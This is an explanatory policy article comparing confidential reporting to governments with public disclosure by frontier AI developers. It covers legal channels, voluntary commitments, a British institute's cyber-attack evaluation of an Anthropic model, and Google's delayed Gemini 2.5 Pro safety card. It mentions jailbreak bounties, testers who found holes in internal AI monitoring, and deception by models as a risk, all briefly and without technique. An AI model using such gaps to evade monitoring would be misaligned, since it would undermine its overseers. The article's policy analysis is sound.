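# Confidential disclosure to governments versus public disclosure by AI developers

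## Who learns what about a frontier AI model, and how

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They learn a great deal about a new model before anyone else does, some of which matters for public safety, such as whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. They can disclose this information publicly, usually by posting a document on their website, or confidentially, by giving it to a government body or an auditor that isn't free to share it.

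Publishing a test lets outside scientists find flaws in it, though they cannot order the company to do anything. Officials who read a confidential report may have the power to act, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the officials understood the report or acted on it.

### What only the developer knows

Before a release, the developer measures how much the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, often by testing a copy with weakened safeguards that customers never get. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sorts the results into tiers. A model reaches the top cyber tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems with no human involved. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may draw out more, so even the developer's knowledge of the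 model is incomplete.

The developer also knows how well its safeguards work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes classifiers (programs that guard against dangerous use), exemptions for trusted users, and bounties for outsiders who find jailbreaks (ways of getting past the safeguards). The company sees which jailbreaks succeed and how long it takes to block them.

Internal use is even harder for outsiders to see. Companies use models in their own research before releasing them, and sometimes never release them, so outsiders have no product to examine. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, but this depends on Anthropic itself making that finding.

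OpenAI lists several ways incidents come to light: automated monitoring and staff reports, which start inside the company, and user complaints and notices from regulators or the press. The last item is security, meaning how the developer protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's controls, and a detailed account of the defences would make the theft easier.

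### Six ways out of the company

| Route | Who can read it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone, rivals and attackers included | Researchers, customers, journalists and legislators, mostly through pressure |
| Report required by law | The agency that the law names | That agency, within its powers |
| Voluntary testing by a government institute | The institute's staff and the developer | The developer, on the institute's advice |
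| Private briefing | The officials in the room | Those officials, if their office has a relevant power |
| Auditor under a non-disclosure agreement | The auditor's team | The developer; the public too, if the auditor may publish a verdict |
| Whistleblower | Whomever the employee tells | A regulator, a court, a legislature or the press |

AI developers usually inform the public through a system card or model card, which describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Its main advantage is that outsiders can find mistakes. *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an opinion piece in the AI newsletter Transformer, cites an independent analyst who read OpenAI's published biology tests for its model o1-preview. The analyst could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. The public also gets a system card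 only if the company chooses to publish one, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without one.

Legally required reports and private briefings both go to government officials, and people often confuse them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the industry's own safety body, distinguishes the two. A required report follows a defined event, such as the critical safety incidents that Californian law obliges developers to report to the state, and information passes only from company to authority. A briefing needs no such event. The developer might tell an agency about a new capability, an early test result or a near miss too minor for a formal report. The two sides settle the terms between themselves, and the developer chooses what to leave out.

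Officials produce their own evidence about a model only when a government institute tests it, because the institute's staff run the model instead of reading about it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, both test models by agreement with developers. A US executive order of June 2026 added a review for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

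Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to read a nearly complete version of its risk report and publish their opinion of it, including whether the company cut too much from the public version. The reviewers are not allowed to reveal what was cut.

Whistleblowers are the only source on the list that the company does not choose. Transformer argues that protecting them makes deception riskier, and so makes everything else a company publishes more believable. Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, but those reports go to its own executives and board.

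Developers also share information with one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, for safety and security purposes only. Governments are not party to the agreement, though the Forum says it is exploring how to share information with them.

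### How a document in government hands stays secret

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless they fit one of nine exemptions. A requester who is refused can appeal and then sue. FOIA covers only records in an agency's control, so it does not cover a test report on a developer's own servers until the developer sends the report to an agency.

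Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act matters most here. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from a person or company. Courts used to ask whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. In 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, the Supreme Court dropped that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Unpublished safety tests that a developer hands over on those terms would probably qualify.

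FOIA's exemptions mostly allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. However, under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses business secrets without legal authority risks a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Agencies must also generally notify a company before releasing its confidential commercial information, so that the company can object. FOIA's third exemption covers records that another statute requires agencies to keep secret, so Congress can write confidentiality into a reporting law.

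Officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may then read it, and the first FOIA exemption lets agencies withhold it from requesters. A developer's own test results do not become classified just because the developer shares them with the government, but officials can classify their own analysis of the same model. The developer's staff might then need clearances to read that analysis.

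FOIA gives US agencies no authority to withhold records from Congress. Britain's Freedom of Information Act has exemptions for information supplied in confidence, for commercial interests and for national security. Officials must weigh the public interest in release before relying on the commercial or security exemption.

### How the present mix arose

The first general promises of disclosure date from 21 July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the full text, available in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the companies undertook to "work toward"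 sharing information with one another and with governments on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get round safeguards. They also undertook to publish a report on every significant new model within the commitments' scope, which was limited to models more powerful than any then on the market.

Under the publishing promise, companies had to include their dangerous-capability evaluations only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and nothing in the text obliged them to give a government whatever they left out.

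President Biden partly filled that gap by executive order three months later. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the federal government. Developers had to describe their training plans, the protection of their model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Section 4.2 did not require developers to publish anything.

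In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA). In commitment VII, they promised public transparency about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where publishing would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Detail withheld under this exception should still go to "trusted actors", including the company's home government, "as appropriate".

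Under this formula the company judges both whether publication would do too much harm and what is appropriate to pass on instead. "Home government" means the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. The signatories included Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China, so the promise of confidential disclosure covers the French and Chinese governments as well as the US government.

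The American government gained a way to examine frontier models itself on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI under which the institute, the forerunner of CAISI, would get access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement does not include a commitment to publish the results, and Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda are not legally binding.

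President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the federal reporting duty, leaving only voluntary arrangements with the federal government. New legal duties came later, chiefly from California and the European Union.

### What developers now promise to tell governments

The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The current frameworks contain less about governments than commitment VII might suggest.

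Anthropic relies mainly on publication. Version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, commits it to a public risk report every three to six months. The company will disclose the existence of each redaction and try to give a brief reason for it. Its most specific promise to inform officials covers models that could replace the scarce experts who can develop new chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic will identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, draft recommendations for early detection and response, and share both with policymakers.

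The governance section contains no general commitment to notify a government when a model crosses a threshold. In version 2.2, of May 2025, Anthropic committed to notifying a relevant US government entity if a model needed protections above the second of its safety levels. The removal of that commitment matters less than it would have in 2025, because Anthropic now handles its duties under laws such as California's in separate documents.

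Under its May 2026 framework, OpenAI will report an incident to the appropriate authorities within the legal deadline if it finds that the law requires a report. Otherwise it will consider whether other outreach is "advisable", including under voluntary commitments. When it published the framework, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it handles the most serious risks. In the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, Google DeepMind said that it aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

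AI companies' safety frameworks typically use discretionary phrases such as "aims", "advisable" and "as appropriate". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found discretionary phrases where a firm commitment would matter most, such as in the decision to pause development. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have issued new documents since. The same problem applies to promises about governments, because an outsider cannot tell whether a company that promised to inform officials "as appropriate" has broken its word.

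## The arguments for private reporting and for publication

People disagree about whether developers should publish material such as detailed test results, incident logs and descriptions of safeguards, though hardly anyone wants them to publish everything they know, or nothing. What a developer should do with this material depends on who would read it, what those readers could do, and whether the developer would write it down at all if it were going to be published.

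### What a published report gives away

Attackers can also read system cards. A detailed account of how a model broke into a test network could teach a criminal to use the model the same way, and a full description of the safeguards shows their weak points. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) apply a practice from software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. They want defenders to get the same head start when a model is found to have a dangerous capability. In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers before release that a model is good at offensive hacking, and the company and the US government use that capability to protect critical infrastructure.

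The comparison with software is imperfect because a software company can patch a flaw, but nobody can patch away a model's skill at hacking. Other developers will also probably build models that are just as good. Secrecy therefore gives defenders time to prepare, and its value depends on how much they get done in that time.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, argues that developers can safely publish general accounts of a risk, especially one that other models have already shown. It favors withholding specific vulnerabilities until the people who can fix them have been warned, and predicts that "security through obscurity" will fail in AI as it has in computing. If this is right, concern about misuse justifies withholding instructions for causing harm and details of unfixed flaws, but gives little reason to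 withhold test scores.

Competitors can learn from disclosures as well. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines what a company might reveal about the models it uses in-house. The share of computing power going to internal work reveals the company's research strategy, and the name of a model's family can reveal a new training run well before release. Publication also carries a safety risk, because companies that see a rival moving computing power into AI research may feel they have to do the same. This could speed up a race that many supporters of publication want to slow down.

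Supporters of publication think that delaying or summarising information solves most of the problems with disclosing it. A developer can tell auditors and regulators about a new model family immediately and the public a little later, or publish normalised figures instead of raw ones. Bommasani and colleagues add that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know. But delays and summaries don't help a company whose internal practices would alarm anyone who heard about them, and that company has the strongest reason to say nothing.

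### Why a firm might confess only in private

The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies stop sharing information when they expect it to lead to penalties or lawsuits, or to help their rivals. It wants to keep voluntary briefings from triggering formal reporting duties, because companies would otherwise say less in them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors worked at Google DeepMind, raises the worse possibility that a developer required to disclose its safety tests may test less rigorously.

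Other industries have long accepted some version of this argument. NASA collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and bank supervisors defend the secrecy of their examinations on the same grounds.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the argument. A firm finds a serious weakness in its own safeguards. If it hides the weakness, it has a 0.2 chance of being found out and losing 100, so its expected loss is 20. If it reports confidentially to the government, it loses 10 in staff time and awkward questions. If it publishes, it loses 30 because customers and journalists react. The firm reports privately because that option has the smallest expected loss.

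If confidential reports leak with probability 0.6, and a leak costs the firm 30, the same as publishing, a private report has an expected cost of 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 28. Silence costs 20, so the firm keeps quiet. Private reporting costs less than silence only if the chance of a leak is below one in three.

| Chance that a hidden flaw comes out | Private channel | Cost of silence | Cost of private report | Cost of publication | What the firm does |
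|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Secure | 20 | 10 | 30 | Reports privately |
| 0.2 | Leaks with probability 0.6 | 20 | 28 | 30 | Stays silent |
| 0.2 | None | 20 | n/a | 30 | Stays silent |
| 0.4 | Leaks with probability 0.6 | 40 | 28 | 30 | Reports privately |
| 0.4 | None | 40 | n/a | 30 | Publishes |

When the chance of discovery is low, removing the private channel gains the public nothing, because the firm stays silent instead. This is the strongest argument for confidentiality. When the chance of discovery rises to 0.4, silence costs the firm 40, publishing costs it 30, and even a leaky private channel costs it only 28. The firm therefore chooses the private channel but would publish without it, so confidentiality deprives the public of a document.

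Whether private reporting adds to disclosure or replaces it therefore depends largely on how likely outsiders are to find out anyway. Protecting whistleblowers raises that likelihood. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a plan that would also raise it, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's, so that they can compare the official account with what staff tell them.

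The same paper describes a real risk of leaks. If a developer shares its board minutes or incident reports with an outside evaluator, a legal order might compel their disclosure, so the developer may refuse to share them. The paper also predicts that some staff will censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, legal rules that shield a company from liability for what it reports. If such a rule cut the cost of a leak from 30 to 10 in the example, a private report that might leak would cost the firm 16, and the firm would start reporting again.

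The example leaves out both a firm's option not to look for flaws and the official who receives the report. The firm's costs are the same whether that official orders a fix or does nothing, but for everyone else the purpose of reporting is to get flaws fixed.

### What changes when everyone can read it

Supporters of publication often start with companies that knew more than they admitted. Bommasani and colleagues describe how American tobacco firms paid in 1954 for public statements stressing scientific uncertainty while their own research confirmed the harm of smoking. They also cite the oil industry. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, published a booklet in 1980 that played down the climate risk, six months after a Stanford engineer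 had warned its private task force that climate change could halt world economic growth.

Both industries concealed their findings and did not report them to a regulator in confidence, so we can't tell from these cases whether confidential reporting would have led to earlier action. The cases do show that a company's public statements can differ from its own research for decades when nobody outside the company can compare the two.

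Publication lets many people make that comparison. Bommasani and colleagues note that thousands of outsiders are willing to test AI models, far more than any company employs. These outsiders also have no contract with the developer to protect. But a smaller number of people with better access can find things that no reader of a system card could. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on internal deployments, give the example of David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States tested unpublished versions of safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI and found jailbreaks, which the companies used to strengthen their defences.

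Publication also makes promises easier to enforce. Although Anthropic belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, it has asked for laws that would force the largest developers to publish. Its proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), would require these developers to post their safety frameworks on their websites, with sensitive details redacted, certify that they are following the frameworks, and publish a system card for each model they deploy. Lying about compliance would be illegal.

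The ban on lying is the part that matters most for employees. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. If a false certificate is illegal, an employee who knows that the company skipped a test can report a violation and be legally protected for doing so. However, the company still writes the framework, and if its promises are as loose as the present ones, it can usually claim truthfully to have kept them.

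The third argument for publication is that keeping reports secret protects bad regulators. Secrecy makes it easier for regulators to end up serving the industry they oversee, which is known as regulatory capture. Officials who aren't allowed to show a report to outside specialists have to rely on people who have already seen the evidence, most of whom work for the company that wrote the report. Also, if an agency punishes a developer based on a secret report, the public can't tell whether the agency is doing its job or retaliating for political reasons.

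Even honest officials may lack the means to respond. Kolt and colleagues say that a government body needs good security, technical expertise, legal authority to act, and independence before it receives these reports. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. When a report is public, other people can help review it, and an official who does nothing has to defend that decision to people who have read it too.

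Public knowledge does not force anyone to act, however. The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet. The states and the tobacco companies did not reach their large settlement until 1998. Publication made it hard for officials to claim ignorance, but it didn't stop the industry from lobbying them.

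### When silence counts as bad news

If buyers and regulators are suspicious enough, a company may publish even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the reasoning in 1981, and economists now call it the unravelling result.

Suppose five developers test their models for safety and score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each can publish its score or keep quiet, but cannot lie about it. If all five keep quiet, customers can only assume that each scored the average, 30. The developers with 40 and 50 scored above that, so they publish. The three still silent now average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. The last two average 15, so the one with 20 publishes. Customers can then work out that the only silent developer scored 10.

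This works only if customers know that each developer has a score, can trust a published score and care about it, and if publishing has no drawbacks for the developer. Frontier AI meets most of these conditions poorly. Companies choose their own tests, so an outsider often can't tell which results exist, and publication has the drawbacks described above. Unravelling had evidently not gone very far by the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they make public. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how the companies reduce them.

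A confidential channel weakens the pressure further, because it gives a developer a respectable reason to stay silent. Suppose many developers are spread evenly across the five scores. Officials have seen the results of half the developers at each score and asked them to say nothing, and customers cannot tell which half.

Some developers are now silent because they are not free to publish, and some of them have excellent models. A developer with 10 or 20 that is free to publish therefore does better by staying silent. With those developers included, the silent group averages about 26, so customers treat any silent developer as a 26, whereas before they would have assumed 10. A developer with 30 that is free to publish still does so.

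The problem is that customers don't know why a company is silent. Officials could publish a list of the developers they had asked to keep quiet, without including any test results. Silence from any developer not on the list would then look bad again.

### Sorting information by sensitivity

Most people who write about disclosure want to send each kind of information to the people who can use it. Kolt and colleagues give the most detailed scheme. Only the government would receive information about how a developer builds and plans to use its models, such as the design of current and upcoming training runs. Test results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses would go to independent experts and other developers as well as the government.

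Only developers that contribute reports would receive any, which gives companies a reason to join. Competitors could receive reports without the name of the company that wrote them, while trustworthy government bodies would see it. To keep developers from joining and then no longer reporting, the scheme could collect a deposit and return it gradually as long as they kept reporting in good faith.

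Their list of recipients leaves out the general public, which would see only what developers already publish. The authors also admit that their categories overlap. A new technique for making a model follow instructions is both commercial know-how and a safeguard, and they offer no rule for deciding who should see it.

O'Brien and colleagues care more about speed. They want Congress to name a coordinator inside the US government to collect reports of dangerous capabilities from developers and independent researchers and pass the important ones to the agencies able to respond. Those agencies would form working groups for particular risks, because O'Brien and colleagues found that nobody was clearly responsible for newer dangers such as deception by models. They also want stronger reporting duties than those in President Biden's executive order, which was still in force when they wrote.

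For models that companies use internally, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and sending the sensitive details to regulators, or to auditors bound by a non-disclosure agreement. The public might learn that a model writes code and generates training data, while the regulators or auditors would learn exactly where in the training process it works and how long it runs without human intervention.

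Every scheme like this needs someone to decide which details are sensitive. If the developer decides, as in the Seoul commitments, it has an obvious interest in counting embarrassing details as sensitive, and secrecy rules written for dangerous details can end up covering those too. An outsider who sees only the summary cannot tell which kind the company left out.

Bommasani and colleagues favour public disclosure when in doubt, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and governments have limited staff. They accept that a government agency or a certified auditor is sometimes the right audience, for example for commercial secrets, provided the agency can keep them safe.

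They also address some scholars' complaint about "transparency washing", in which everyone pursues disclosure and nothing else changes. They recommend publishing to a wide audience, so that journalists, researchers and campaigners can press for action alongside governments, and settling in advance how someone will analyse the information and base decisions on it. A confidential report to an office with no plan for using it could be transparency washing too, and outsiders would find it harder to notice.

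### Opening almost everything

The AI 2040 plan, a proposed deal between the United States and China to slow AI development and make it safer, goes much further. Its preferred version would make nearly all frontier research public as it happens, including code, algorithms and the models' written reasoning. Model weights, some training data and a few other items would stay secret.

Training and experiments would take place in data centres that both governments monitor. The weights and other secret items would go into a database that no human can open directly. Everything else would go into a second database. Anyone could request material from it, and that material would then become public. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the same data centres and run their own experiments on models still in training.

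To protect the weights, the plan would limit all data leaving the site to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a terabyte would take nearly twelve days to get out. This would slow a thief but not stop one, so the plan also relies on the public record of outgoing data.

The plan's supporters think bad decisions by governments and companies are a bigger danger than leaked algorithms. Under ordinary secrecy, a few officials would decide which training methods are safe, advised mainly by the companies they regulate. If the evidence were public, rival companies, academics and courts could test the argument that a method is safe. Companies would also have less reason to race, because competitors would see any new algorithm immediately. It would be much harder to conceal that a model had been trained to favour its maker or a government.

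Openness on this scale has serious drawbacks, several of which the plan's supporters acknowledge. They estimate, very roughly, that about two thirds of new algorithms would leak to secret projects elsewhere, compared with about 14% if researchers worked sealed inside the data centres. They also concede part of the candour argument, that companies might avoid research that makes them look bad if they could never hide the results. The plan also depends on an agreement between two rival governments and on monitored data centres, neither of which exists, so for now it is more useful for testing the arguments than as a policy that a single developer could adopt.

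### One result in three layers

One test illustrates how these positions differ. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete it.

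The information has three layers: the score, the method behind it, and the transcripts, which fully record what the model did in each attempt. None of the writers above discusses this test, so the table applies their principles to it.

| Layer | Private reporting alone | Sorting by sensitivity | Publication with redactions | AI 2040 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Officials | Public | Public | Public |
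| Method | Officials | Summary to the public, details to vetted experts | Public, apart from dangerous details | Public |
| Transcripts | Officials | Officials and vetted experts | Withheld | Public, unless the rules class them as dangerous |

Kolt and colleagues would restrict publication more than the second column suggests. Their scheme sends evaluation results to governments, participating developers and independent experts, so the public might not even receive the score.

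The score by itself is alarming and hard to interpret, but readers can judge it if they know the method. AISI explained that the simulated network had no active defenders, that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the testers had told it to attack and given it access to the network. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell whether a well-defended system would withstand an attack. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and AISI expected the model to do better with more. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation built around industrial equipment.

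Even the number of attempts is useful, because readers told only that a model "succeeded" could not estimate its success rate or judge whether a newer version had improved. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of the model, which AISI tested the following month, finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result is about 26% to 88%, so the improvement on this simulation alone could be luck. The newer version also completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which makes real progress more likely.

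Published results also let sceptics challenge Anthropic's claims. Some thought the company had exaggerated the model's abilities, and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* uses public evidence to test the company's claims, which would have been impossible if the evaluators had reported only to ministers.

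The transcripts are the hardest part to classify as public or confidential. An expert could use them to check whether the model succeeded through general skill or by exploiting a quirk of the simulation, and whether the testers counted the steps correctly, but an attacker could use them as a worked example. AISI's post contains the score and much of the method but no transcripts, so an outsider who suspects a quirk has to take the institute's word that there wasn't one.

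## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model card and the promise to publish

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, on 25 March 2025, it published no safety results. The first results on dangerous capabilities came out almost five weeks later, and Google did not confirm until late August that AISI had tested the model.

### Five weeks without results

Google described the March release as "experimental", but TIME reported that within days it had opened the model to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had run internal tests before the release and that a report was coming. The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google used experimental releases to collect feedback and would publish a model card when it launched the production version. Google had still not published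 a card on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared its conduct with its promises to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024.

Most of the dates below come from TIME and from *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did | What the public could read about safety |
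|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Released the experimental version | Nothing |
| 16 April | Published a short model card | Automated content-safety scores |
| 28 April | Expanded the card to 17 pages | Results on dangerous capabilities, and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| 9 May | Updated the card for a new version | Results for both versions |
| Late June | Published a longer technical report | More detail, but still no names of outside testers |
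| 29 August | Replied to an open letter | The names of AISI and three other testers |

The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compared the model with its rivals on twelve capability benchmarks but gave only five safety-related scores, all as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of Google's text-safety policies, for instance, had fallen by 3.6 percentage points. Google did not give the older model's rate, so readers could not work out how often the new model violated the policies. Google also wrote that it had tested for dangerous capabilities under its safety framework, but left the results for a later report.

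Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported his two explanations for the missing results, which were that Google might not have finished its tests or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until the full release. Nobody outside the company could tell which was true. A Google spokesperson said any suggestion of broken commitments was "inaccurate".

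The later editions contained much more. Google's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards, and sets alert thresholds well below them. In the 9 May edition, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level. But it had passed the alert threshold for giving significant help with major cyberattacks, and Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March version had solved 6 of 8 easy tasks, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

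Anyone could use the model for 34 days before outsiders could read any results of this kind. The delay probably did little direct harm, because the model was below the critical level. But the public could learn that only afterwards, and only from Google. The delay also gave people who defend computer networks less warning that the next version could be considerably more dangerous.

Even the long edition left out the outside testers' findings. In the section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google reported only its own tests. It had not asked experts to assess the model's open-ended answers on chemistry, and noted that the outside testers covered that subject. The public therefore got only multiple-choice scores for chemistry.

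The wording also changed slightly between editions. Google wrote in April that its evaluations took place "prior to release", and in May only that it had conducted them. This may be mere editing, since the later card covers two versions of the model, but it makes the timing of the tests less clear.

### When AISI received the model

Nolan and Kahn had asked Google in April whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes, and Google did not answer. PauseAI's British branch then organised an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Sixty legislators had signed it when it came out on 29 August, and 63 have now signed. They include members of the UK Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

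PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) demands that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government bodies and outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments. Google said that its models undergo safety checks by AISI and other outside testers as part of development, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It gave TIME the same statement, and also told the magazine that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis and that AISI had received the model only after the release on 25 March.

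The timing of AISI's tests matters most, and it does not appear in the statement that both outlets quoted. Someone who read only the statement could conclude that AISI had checked the model before the public got it. The evidence for the later date is TIME's paraphrase of what Google told it, which gives no day or month. AISI's tests may therefore have influenced the May version or the final release in June, but they could not have influenced the decision to release the experimental version. Google's account in April is consistent with this, since the only pre-release tests its spokesperson listed were internal.

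### Does showing a model to the government keep a promise to publish?

Whether Google kept its promise depends on which promise is meant. The White House commitments called for a public report on every significant new model, which a private test by a government institute does not provide. Google's better defence is that the text sets no deadline. Transformer, which criticised the company, accepts that the commitment may not require a card on the day of release. If so, Google kept this promise when it published its card, though people had by then been using the model for weeks without one.

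At Seoul, Google also agreed to explain publicly how governments take part in its risk assessments, if they do. Testing by AISI does not satisfy this commitment, because the testing is what Google had promised to explain. PauseAI regards the months of silence as an outright violation. Google could reply that the Seoul text sets no deadline either, and that it gave the explanation in August. But an explanation given five months after the release, in answer to a campaign, is little use to someone deciding in April whether to rely on the model.

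Under the Seoul exception, companies that don't publish sensitive details should share them with their home government, so having done that would be a good defense for not publishing. The exception fits Google's conduct badly. Google's home government is the United States government, but the institute it named in August was British. Google also did not claim that the results were too sensitive to publish. It explained the delay by calling the release experimental, and then published many of the results itself.

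AISI's testing can't easily reassure members of the public who never learn what it found, because knowing that a model was tested doesn't tell them whether the tests found problems.

The letter did produce one result. Google answered the question about AISI when legislators and journalists asked together, after ignoring it when journalists asked in April. This was a modest success for public pressure. The confidential channel alone would not have produced it, because AISI already knew whether it had the model.

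Google's competitors had similar lapses. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing the tool, as long as Google took to publish its first card. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by the end of August. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said his group had singled out Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

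### Scoring what companies publish

Two research projects have tried to measure disclosure across the industry. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the 2023 promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked whether each of 16 companies had met them, using only material that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team discussed the rest.

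Companies scored an average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Google scored 77% and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Google's high score was based on evidence from before 2025, and it did not predict the company's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card less than three months into that year.

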